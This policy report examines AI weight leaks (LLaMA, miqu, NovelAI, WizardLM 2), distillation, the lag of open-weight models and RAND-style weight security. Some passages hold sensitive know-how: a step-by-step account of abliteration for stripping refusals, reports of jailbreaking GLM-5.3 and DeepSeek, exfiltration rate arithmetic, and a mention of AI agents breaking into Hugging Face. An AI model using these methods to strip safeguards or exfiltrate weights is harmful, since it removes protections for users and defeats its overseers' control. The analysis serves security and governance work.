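Miqu was derived from Llama 2, an open-weight model. Mistral privately improved the weights Meta had published and shared the result with a customer, whose employee leaked it.

A release rule strict enough to stop Meta from publishing Llama 2 would have prevented Mistral from building miqu on it. Mistral might still have built a similar model, since it could train models from scratch, as it did with Mistral 7B. Mensch presented Llama 2 as a way to start working with customers quickly, so without it Mistral would probably have had its model later.

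A release rule that applied only to the most capable models would not have covered Llama 2. Mistral's further training then brought it considerably closer to the most capable models. A weight-security duty on Mistral would have covered that improvement, which was the only part of the resulting model that wasn't already public. A release rule with a high threshold therefore leaves more for a security duty to cover.

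As with LLaMA, stronger defences on the developer's own servers would not have prevented the leak. Unless Mistral had offered only hosted access, the duty to protect the weights would have had to cover the customer's copy, and the customer may have been in another country. If that country was a party to the agreement, its government could have imposed the same precautions. Otherwise, sending the weights there would itself have defeated the agreement's purpose, and only a release rule covering transfers to customers could have prevented that.

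### NovelAI and WizardLM 2

An earlier case involved a break-in. NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and generating anime-style pictures, run by the American company Anlatan. It launched its picture generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later, a data breach put NovelAI's source code on the internet.

The weights seem to have leaked too. In a takedown notice that GitHub published on 30 November, Anlatan (2022) complained that a user was distributing "our model and development code", for the second time. The user's repository held some of the company's internal code and download links for more of the leaked software. Anlatan listed 23 copies of the repository that other people had made. Many of the repositories had "4chan" and "lowvram" in their names, which suggests that somebody had adapted the software for graphics cards with little memory.

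Some weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. A Hugging Face discussion of the image model Anything v3.0 includes the text of a complaint that Anlatan apparently sent to Google in November 2022 about a notebook that distributed leaked checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). An anonymous poster supplied the text, and another user warned people not to trust throwaway accounts. Anlatan's notice to GitHub is more credible because the company swore to its accuracy under penalty of perjury.

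Like miqu, the NovelAI image generator was a modified version of an openly released model, in this case Stable Diffusion. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) describes how users easily got around Stable Diffusion's filters after its release in August 2022. Pornography made with its offshoots spread quickly, including images resembling real people who hadn't consented. People could therefore already make such pictures before the break-in at NovelAI. The leak gave them a version that was better at anime, and it is hard to attribute much additional harm to that.

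In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM 2, which the company claimed was one of the most powerful open-weight language models to date, and deleted them a few hours later. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* cited a report in The Information that the team had accidentally missed the toxicity testing Microsoft required before a release. Several people who had downloaded the model before the deletion uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft declined to comment.

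WizardLM 2 doesn't fit the definition of a leak neatly, since Microsoft's own staff published the weights on purpose. But the company hadn't approved publishing them untested, so it is closer to a mistaken open-weight release. The case shows that a release rule also needs working controls inside a company, because the company can break the rule unintentionally if a single team can publish a model before anyone checks that the tests are complete.

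The table puts these cases beside LLaMA's. It covers well-documented incidents and is not a complete count.

| Date | Model | Who lost control of the copy | Route | Nearness to the best models of the day | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | NovelAI's picture generator | Anlatan, the developer | Break-in | Specialised in anime, so hard to compare | Repeated takedown notices, but copies kept appearing |
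| March 2023 | LLaMA | Probably an approved applicant | Torrent linked on 4chan | Behind GPT-3.5 and far behind GPT-4 | Takedown notices, then many derivative models |
| January 2024 | miqu | A customer of Mistral | Upload by a customer's employee | Close to GPT-4 on one test, level with or above Mixtral on most | No takedown demand, and a higher-precision version within days |
| April 2024 | WizardLM 2 | Microsoft, the developer | Publication before required tests | Among the strongest open-weight models, according to Microsoft | Deletion within hours, but users had already copied it |

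Better security on the developer's own network would have helped in only one of these four cases. Tighter control over recipients might have prevented the LLaMA and miqu leaks, and a proper approval step would have caught the WizardLM 2 release. Judging by these cases, a duty to secure model weights that covered only hacking would not address most incidents of this kind.

The record is a poor guide to how often each route succeeds, because people notice a model posted on 4chan but not a copy in an intelligence agency's data centre. The table is therefore bound to overrepresent careless recipients relative to spies. None of the four models was a leading laboratory's best at the time, so these cases are weak evidence of how well such a laboratory protects the weights of its best model.

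### Incidents that exposed no weights

In 2026, Anthropic had several security failures that are easy to confuse with weight leaks. On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported that descriptions of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had been in a publicly accessible data store. In one of them, a draft blog post, the company wrote that the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with early customers and called it the most capable it had built. Rivals could learn from the exposed files that the model existed, but could not use them to run it.

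In April an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos. One expert, Lindner, argued in Fortune (2026) that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, China must have done so already. This is a guess about use of the model, not possession of its weights. Someone else's login can be enough to get into a hosted service, but stealing the weights requires copying a very large file out of the developer's systems unnoticed.

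The episode gives some idea of what a leak of such a model would mean. Mozilla said that week that it had used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. An attacker with the weights could search for flaws in the same way without telling anyone. LLaMA could not have done anything comparable. How dangerous Mythos was remained in dispute. Lindner was unsure how much was hype, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of it "fear-based marketing".

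Anthropic also accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error in March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reported that Anthropic had GitHub remove more than 8,000 copies and adaptations, but one programmer had already used AI to rewrite the code in other languages, and that version stayed available. The code contained techniques that Anthropic uses to make its models work as agents, which could help competitors. It did not contain the models, so anyone using Claude with the leaked code still had to go through Anthropic.

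Counting thefts from headlines would give too high a figure, because headlines can present distillation as model theft. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) covers the source-code leak and an accusation that Chinese firms had used networks of accounts to extract capabilities from Claude. The accusation describes distillation, and nobody in that case had taken the weights. Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports a September warning from American security agencies that also describes distillation.

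### What the lack of confirmed thefts is worth

There may have been more thefts than have been publicly confirmed. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed thefts as of December 2025, but they mentioned other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

NovelAI looks like a counterexample to the claim by Bengio and colleagues. The company suffered a breach, then told GitHub, under penalty of perjury, that a user was distributing its model. But Bengio and colleagues were writing about general-purpose AI, which may exclude an anime image generator. They may also have counted the case as a leak because the weights ended up in public, or wanted better confirmation than a takedown notice, which doesn't show how the person who first took the files got them.

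Their statement is probably too strong as a claim about all AI models, and would be safer if it referred only to leading general-purpose ones. NovelAI matters more as an example of how a theft can become known than for its technology. Somebody posted the files, so the company had to respond in public. If the intruder had kept them private, Anlatan might have said nothing, or might never have found out that the weights had been stolen.

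For a secret theft to appear on a public list, the victim has to notice it and disclose it, which could frighten customers and investors. Bengio and colleagues point out that governments have classified intelligence on threats that developers cannot see, so a government may learn of a theft that the company missed. But announcing the theft could expose the government's source.

As a made-up example, suppose developers notice half of all thefts and disclose one in five of those. Each theft then has a one-in-ten chance of becoming known. If the thefts are independent in this respect, the chance that ten thefts all stay hidden is 0.9^10, or about 35%. For twenty thefts, it is about 12%.

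Under these assumptions, an empty list is modest evidence against thefts. The list would certainly be empty if no thefts had taken place, so seeing it empty should cut the odds of ten thefts, relative to none, to about a third of what they were. If nine thefts in ten became public, an empty list would practically rule out ten thefts. The conclusion depends almost entirely on how often thefts become public, and nobody has good data on that.

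Developers' actions may be better evidence of how seriously they take the risk. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of the weights. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, reported that the delay might be extended in January. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

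Anthropic accepted a six-week delay while racing its rivals, which suggests it thought its existing protection wasn't enough for its next model. The delay was also meant to give the company time to work on alignment, so it's unclear how much of it was for security. Critics suspected that Anthropic's safeguards also served its competitive interests. Even so, the announcement is a rare case of a leading developer delaying a model's training partly to secure its weights, with no known theft forcing it to.

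## Measurements of how AI capabilities reach outsiders

Leaks have supplied only a small part of the AI that outsiders can run today. Between mid-2022 and December 2026, the strongest downloadable model was a leaked one for about seven months at most, and one its developer had chosen to publish for the rest of the time. Outsiders have also gained capabilities through distillation, which is harder to measure because nobody copies a file.

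### Planned releases and leaks since 2022

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), prepared for a guest lecture at Harvard, lists the key open-weight models since 2023 with their dates. The table adds the two leaks and some models from 2022 and late 2026.

| Period | Strongest downloadable models | How they became public |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to February 2023 | GPT-NeoX, BLOOM, Flan-T5 | Planned release |
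| March to June or July 2023 | LLaMA | Leak |
| July 2023 to January 2024 | Llama 2, then Mixtral | Planned release |
| Late January to April 2024 | miqu | Leak |
| April to December 2024 | Llama 3, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V3 | Planned release |
| 2025 | DeepSeek R1, then Qwen3, Kimi K2 and others | Planned release |
| 2026 | GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Planned release |

LLaMA was the strongest model with publicly available weights for three months if Falcon overtook it, or four and a half if Llama 2 did. Miqu held that position for less than three months. Picking the strongest model takes some judgement, because old tests become too easy to separate newer models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compares models era by era for this reason. It calls Llama 2 the first open model to approach the best closed ones.

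Most of the leading downloadable models since January 2025 have come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). An agreement without China would therefore not cover the main source of downloadable models, however well American companies guarded their own.

A leak can add little when a developer already plans to release a model's weights. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said its GLM-5.3 model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time to test and strengthen its controls. A leak on the first day would have given outsiders the weights two weeks early.

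Only 23 of the 324 downloadable models tracked in the chart *How far behind is open-source AI?* beat every earlier open model, so few releases raised the limit of what outsiders could do. A release rule that covered only record-setting models would have had to stop about two dozen releases, but regulators would have needed to identify them in advance. The rule would also have missed small models that run on cheap hardware, which can matter to outsiders without setting a record.

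### How far behind the downloadable models are

The time a leak saves outsiders depends on how soon somebody would have published a similar model anyway. The open-weight lag gives a rough estimate. Researchers calculate it by taking a downloadable model and measuring how much earlier the first closed model that performed as well was released.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored as high and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Its score of 337 matched one that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best downloadable model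 on 3 December, by which time it was 93 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship releases were between 71 days (Llama 3.1) and 130 days (DeepSeek R1) behind when their weights came out.

A model's lag is smallest on release day and grows by a day each day until a better model replaces it. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in late July 2026. By early November, someone still using it would have been about 190 days behind.

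Epoch AI, a research group, got a similar result with its own index, which combines many benchmarks. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or eight points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate of three months, from October 2025.

The lag can also be measured by the length of the tasks a model can do. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) used data from METR, an independent evaluator, on the longest tasks that models complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would take to do it. The length closed models could manage doubled every 5.5 months, and open models reached any given length about 4.4 months later. At any moment, closed models could therefore do tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as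 long as open models could. When the best closed model managed a twelve-hour task, the best open one managed about seven hours.

Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This forecast is shaky, partly because some open developers train on closed models' answers, which may help them follow closed models more than overtake them. Mozilla also has a stake in the success of open AI.

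These figures probably make open models look somewhat better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by roughly four to six months on the nine with public questions, but by eight to ten months on the eight with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and models that benefit more from this will look closer to the best models than they are. The two groups of benchmarks may also test different skills, which could explain the difference.

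The same study found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek R1 appeared. The chart of 324 models shows it narrowing from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months more recently. Both show the gap shrinking suddenly around the start of 2025, but the trend since then depends on the tests used, so it would be unwise to plan an agreement that assumes the gap is shrinking or growing.

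### Why the lag in cybersecurity looks longer

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, about twice Raschka's figure. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

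Some of the difference comes from timing, because Epoch published its estimate on 16 October, nearly three weeks before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. The indexes also test different skills, and closed models had recently made a big advance in cyber ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen. After a jump like that, the lag grows until developers of open models match it.

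The measured lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka counted only those that the public could use, which excludes Mythos Preview because Anthropic offered it only to selected defenders. Measuring from when such a model first exists, instead of when the public gets it, makes the lag longer.

AISI's own comparison in mid-2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, shows that the measured gap depends heavily on the test. AISI first gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need a decade of security experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it.

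AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall either from lacking a hacking skill or from being unable to sustain a long plan. AISI's overall estimate of the lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models from most of 2025.

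Open models sometimes lag less in cybersecurity than they do overall. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that the open model GLM-5.2 was similar overall to a closed model released six months earlier, but similar in cyber ability to one released four months earlier.

| Source | What was tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December 2026 |
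| Epoch AI | General index | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Trend across models | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | Several | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| CAISI | General and cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
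| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

### What the scores miss

A model can lag by only a few months and still achieve much less. Raschka's index puts Kimi K3 about three months behind at release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that American and British government testers gave K3 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, and it never managed the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average.

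A model can be dangerous even if it trails the best ones. Epoch AI researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

The lag before similar capabilities reach outsiders gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived within about five months of the Mythos announcement. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight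 model. If someone had leaked Mythos in April, the defenders would have lost those months.

The published lags also leave out models that laboratories have built but not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A leak or theft of an unreleased model could therefore put outsiders further ahead than the lag suggests.

### How much comes through distillation

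Closed developers have accused several companies behind the leading open-weight models of distilling closed models, which means training on those models' answers. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account may not have looked unusual.

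In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models. The agencies say that the Chinese government was probably aware of this and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions by buying access through resellers' proxies, which the agencies call "transfer stations". They are also said to have spread requests across cloud providers and shared premium subscriptions among teams.

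Some of the details can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but most of those models came out after DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Later updates of V3 and R1 could explain why some of them are listed, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, after the stated period. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to run, so nobody would have needed a fraudulent account to use it.

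These mistakes are a reason to be careful with the specifics, but they don't refute the main accusation, which the companies' own disclosures support. The warning doesn't measure how much distillation improved any model. Distillation probably contributed little by volume, since LLaMA, a small model by current standards, trained on more than a trillion tokens in 2023, and billions of tokens would be a small fraction of a modern training run.

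The number of answers is a poor guide to their usefulness, however, because developers use them as examples late in training, when a few can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Stanford used only 52,000 examples to train Alpaca. Answers that show a closed model's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful, and the agencies say the companies sought them out.

Kimi K3 gives some idea of how fast distillation could work. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 became available around 9 June 2026, and Moonshot published K3's weights in late July. If the accusation is correct, Moonshot collected the answers and used them within about seven weeks, so distillation probably shaped only the last stages of training.

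Z.ai's own work accounts for at least some of GLM-5.3's cyber ability. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company added training data and exercises to make the model a better programming agent, and this also made it better at finding security flaws. Distillation may have improved the starting model, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

Distilled models may also look more capable than they are. According to ASIS International, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned in an April 2026 memo that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. A weight leak transfers all of a model's abilities, including those that no benchmark measures.

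Distillation mostly helps companies that already have chips and skilled engineers, because they still have to train a model. Other outsiders benefit when those companies release the resulting models' weights. Five of the six accused companies have models in Lambert's timeline of open-weight releases. An ability can pass from a closed American model to a Chinese one through hosted access, and from there to anyone through an open-weight release. Guarding the American company's weights doesn't prevent the first step, and a release rule could prevent the second only if it applied to the Chinese company.

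### What happens to weights after publication

People soon alter published models to remove their refusals. According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with labels such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards. The site took down one model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained in November.

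Abliteration removes most of a language model's ability to refuse requests, without new training. At each layer, the model represents its input as a long list of numbers, and these lists differ in a consistent way between requests it refuses and ones it answers. Someone with the weights can run both kinds of request and average the difference to get a direction, *r*, scaled to length one. They then replace each weight matrix *W* that writes to the list with *W* − *r*(*rᵀW*), which removes everything it would have written along *r*. In a toy model whose lists have two numbers, if *r* points along the first, a layer that would have written (3, 5) now writes (0, 5). The model's other skills usually get slightly worse.

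The count of 6,500 overstates the number of distinct models, since people often upload the same one at several sizes. It also leaves out altered copies on private machines and doesn't measure how many people use the models. Attackers often don't need an altered copy. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusal by asking a few more times.

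Removing a model from a website is even less effective once people share it by torrent. A torrent file contains a digital fingerprint for each piece of the model, so downloaders can check that a piece is exact without trusting the person who sent it. The download works as long as the people online hold every piece between them. Some users make torrents in case a site deletes a model, as one user did with miqu. A torrent stops working when people stop sharing it, but people would probably try hardest to keep the models that governments would most want to remove.

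Licences don't restrain these users much either. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review only from companies with revenue above $10 billion, and Kimi K3's licence requires only some large commercial users to sign a separate agreement, according to Lambert.

### Who could run a leaked model

The largest models now need more memory than individuals usually have, which limits who could use one after a leak. Memory is the first obstacle because a chip must reread the weights for every token it produces. The table gives approximate limits for quantised copies at half a byte per weight, with a tenth of the memory reserved for the model's working data.

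| Hardware | Fast memory | Largest model it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Two high-end gaming cards | 48 gigabytes | About 85 billion weights |
| One server with eight data-centre chips | About 1,100 gigabytes | About 2 trillion weights |
| Two such servers | About 2,250 gigabytes | About 4 trillion weights |

Miqu fits on the gaming cards, but Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion weights, needs the server. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at this precision, so it needs two servers. Each server costs several hundred thousand dollars, which a well-funded criminal group could afford but most individuals couldn't.

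An outsider without AI chips could still run some of these models slowly. Ergo uses only about 55 billion of its weights, or 27.5 gigabytes, for each token. A server with enough ordinary memory can read about 500 gigabytes a second, which limits it to around 18 tokens a second. If it had to process the 100 million tokens of one of AISI's simulated attacks at that speed, the attack would take about two months. A data-centre chip reads its memory about ten times as fast, and eight of them together could in principle do the job in less than a day.

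A shortage of chips limits how much work a non-party can do with a leaked model more than it limits whether the non-party can run the model at all. A ministry with one server could use the model to look for flaws in a rival's software, but could not run thousands of copies at once. The draft treaty that keeps AI chips from non-parties would tighten this limit and make a leak less useful to them, but it would not affect chips they already owned or could rent through a front company.

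Open-weight models are cheap to rent. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models they matched. Anyone can rent an open-weight model because many companies host it legally. A company that hosted a leaked model would risk a lawsuit, so people least able to buy their own hardware would find a leaked model harder to rent than an open-weight one.

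The hardware limit also weakens over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year or less, because developers train and publish better small models. A leaked model doesn't become easier to run on its own, so a release rule that stopped developers from publishing small models would also slow the spread of a given ability to individuals.

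### What figures from a permissive period can't show

All of these measurements come from years in which developers could publish almost any model. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The three-month lag exists because companies such as Moonshot keep publishing models. Leaks may make up a small share of the record partly because people gain little by leaking a model when others will soon release an equally capable one for free. That could change if open release stopped.

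The evidence on distillation has a similar limit, because the companies the agencies accuse could buy access to nearly every leading model, directly or through a reseller. If developers offered their best models only to vetted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, distillers would have less output to train on and thieves would have more reason to steal the weights.

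## Security studies: how well weights can be protected

A duty to secure model weights is useful only if developers can meet it. Most discussion of whether they can uses a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. Both AI companies and their critics have adopted the scale.

### How RAND made its list of attacks

The study drew on interviews with 32 experts, though its conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and the others were national-security officials, people from the security industry, independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. The study also drew on academic papers, security reports and government documents, and on workshops where the experts could discuss the draft results with one another.

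*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, sorts attackers into five categories by money, skill and staff, ranging from hobbyists to the most capable states. It lists 38 routes to a company's weights. Each route was included because there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world or, where there was none, because experts thought it likely to emerge or knew of cases that nobody had made public.

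Many of the routes are familiar kinds of computer break-in, through software flaws, stolen logins or a forgotten copy with weaker protection. Others involve entering a building, compromising a supplier, or bribing, threatening or planting an employee. RAND also counts distillation as a route.

The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker, estimating how likely a single operation is to get closer to the weights of an average technology company with basic protection. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker categories and higher for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook them. RAND concluded that strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, since good encryption doesn't stop an employee who has the key.

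### The five security levels

Each security level describes the protection a system needs against one category of attacker. RAND suggests measures for each level, in addition to those for the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encryption, access logs, a second login check |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
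| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own staff | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encrypted processing, four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

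Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. A duty to meet level 2 would therefore not require companies to protect the weights from dishonest or careless employees.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a level 5 attack as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. That is more than it costs to develop a leading model. A state might still prefer theft because it lacks the chips or engineers to train its own model. It can also reuse tools from earlier operations, which makes each new operation cheaper.

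RAND meant the measures as a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard. A company could adopt every measure listed for level 3 and still lose its weights to criminals.

### How far to trust the levels

RAND's scores are rough summaries of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack routes. They largely agreed about weaker attackers and ordinary computer break-ins, but their opinions varied much more about states, physical entry, suppliers and spies.

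The experts were similarly split over the levels themselves. They broadly agreed on what levels 1 and 2 should include, but some thought the measures for level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An agreement that had to keep weights from a major intelligence service would depend on the levels on which the experts agree least.

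Nobody has measured how often attackers try to steal weights or how often they succeed, so the levels can't be checked against actual thefts. Many of RAND's national-security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This supports assuming that few thefts of weights would be disclosed, which makes the lack of confirmed thefts less reassuring.

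The scores also date from 2024, before AI models became good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Some criminal groups can probably now do what RAND's experts expected only of states, although defenders have the same tools. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so developers also have to plan for attacks by AI systems.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

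Every copy of the weights must be guarded, and anyone who can copy them could leak them or have their login stolen by someone who will. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each such person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a leak in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 63% with 1,000 people (1 − 0.999^1000) and about 2% with 20.

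RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the company cut that number to something like the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

A company can avoid some of this trade-off by letting staff use the weights only through small, carefully examined programs that make copying difficult but still let researchers run experiments. Anthropic also requires two people to authorise access to its weights, so a dishonest employee should not be able to get them alone.

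### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are far larger than the answers a model produces, so a developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. At about four bytes per token, a service producing a million tokens a second sends out 4 megabytes a second. If the developer capped the connection at that rate, a two-terabyte model would take nearly six days to copy out, compared with four and a half hours at one gigabit per second.

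A thief who used the whole connection would cut off customers and draw attention. Using 1% of it would take about 19 months, or five months for a quantised copy a quarter of the size. By then, the developer would have had many chances to notice the theft, and the model would be out of date.

Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its security systems can block unusual traffic, and the company expects eventually to make the limits low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure too. Some called it incredibly useful and cheap, while others thought it would be ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work. My calculation for text simplifies a real laboratory's situation, because researchers also move large files for good reasons.

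A thief could also try to hide the weights in traffic that looks normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's output for signs of this, to make such a theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on the connection that would hold even if an attacker took over the software. Larger transfers between sites would have to be carried on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this might make training one model across several distant data centres infeasible, which is a serious drawback for a company racing its competitors.

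Limits on a network connection don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, so RAND's higher security levels add guards, searches and bans on personal devices near the weights.

### Encrypted processing and sealed hardware

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or in transit. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to run a model, and someone who controls the machine may be able to copy them then. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip first proves to whoever holds the key that it is running approved code, then decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's owner and other software on the machine can't read.

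RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a good next step, but in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production use. Two years later, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked it the fourth-highest priority in AI security in Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), *AI Security Priorities*. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, though RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

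Thiergart and colleagues found that current chips fall short of level 5. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection depends on a separate processor. Manufacturers also don't promise protection against physical attacks. That gap matters most when a customer runs the model in its own building, because the customer has physical access to the machine.

Banks hold secret keys in hardware security modules. These devices do calculations with a key without revealing it, and tampering with them should not expose it. RAND recommended developing a similar device for AI that would take in questions and send out answers while keeping the weights inside.

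Participants in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked a tamper-proof module for weights, which engineers still had to design and build, eighth in importance. Such a module is much harder to make than the devices banks use to protect secret keys, because a key takes up a few dozen or a few hundred bytes, whereas a leading model can fill a terabyte and needs a whole server of chips to run.

### Where developers stand in 2026

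Anthropic has published more than most developers about its security. With Claude Opus 4, it adopted its ASL-3 standard, which uses more than 100 security controls. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and is different from RAND's similarly named level 3. It is meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, according to the company's policy as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It also covers state-sponsored programmes, but only those that use broad, untargeted techniques.

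The same review criticised Anthropic for being vague about the resources it would devote to containment and giving no numerical threshold. Without one, outsiders can't easily judge whether the company has met its own standard.

In August 2026, Anthropic admitted that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). It said its safeguards did not protect against sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no leading developer met that standard. The admission is credible because it was against the company's interest, although the claim that no other leading developer did better made it less embarrassing.

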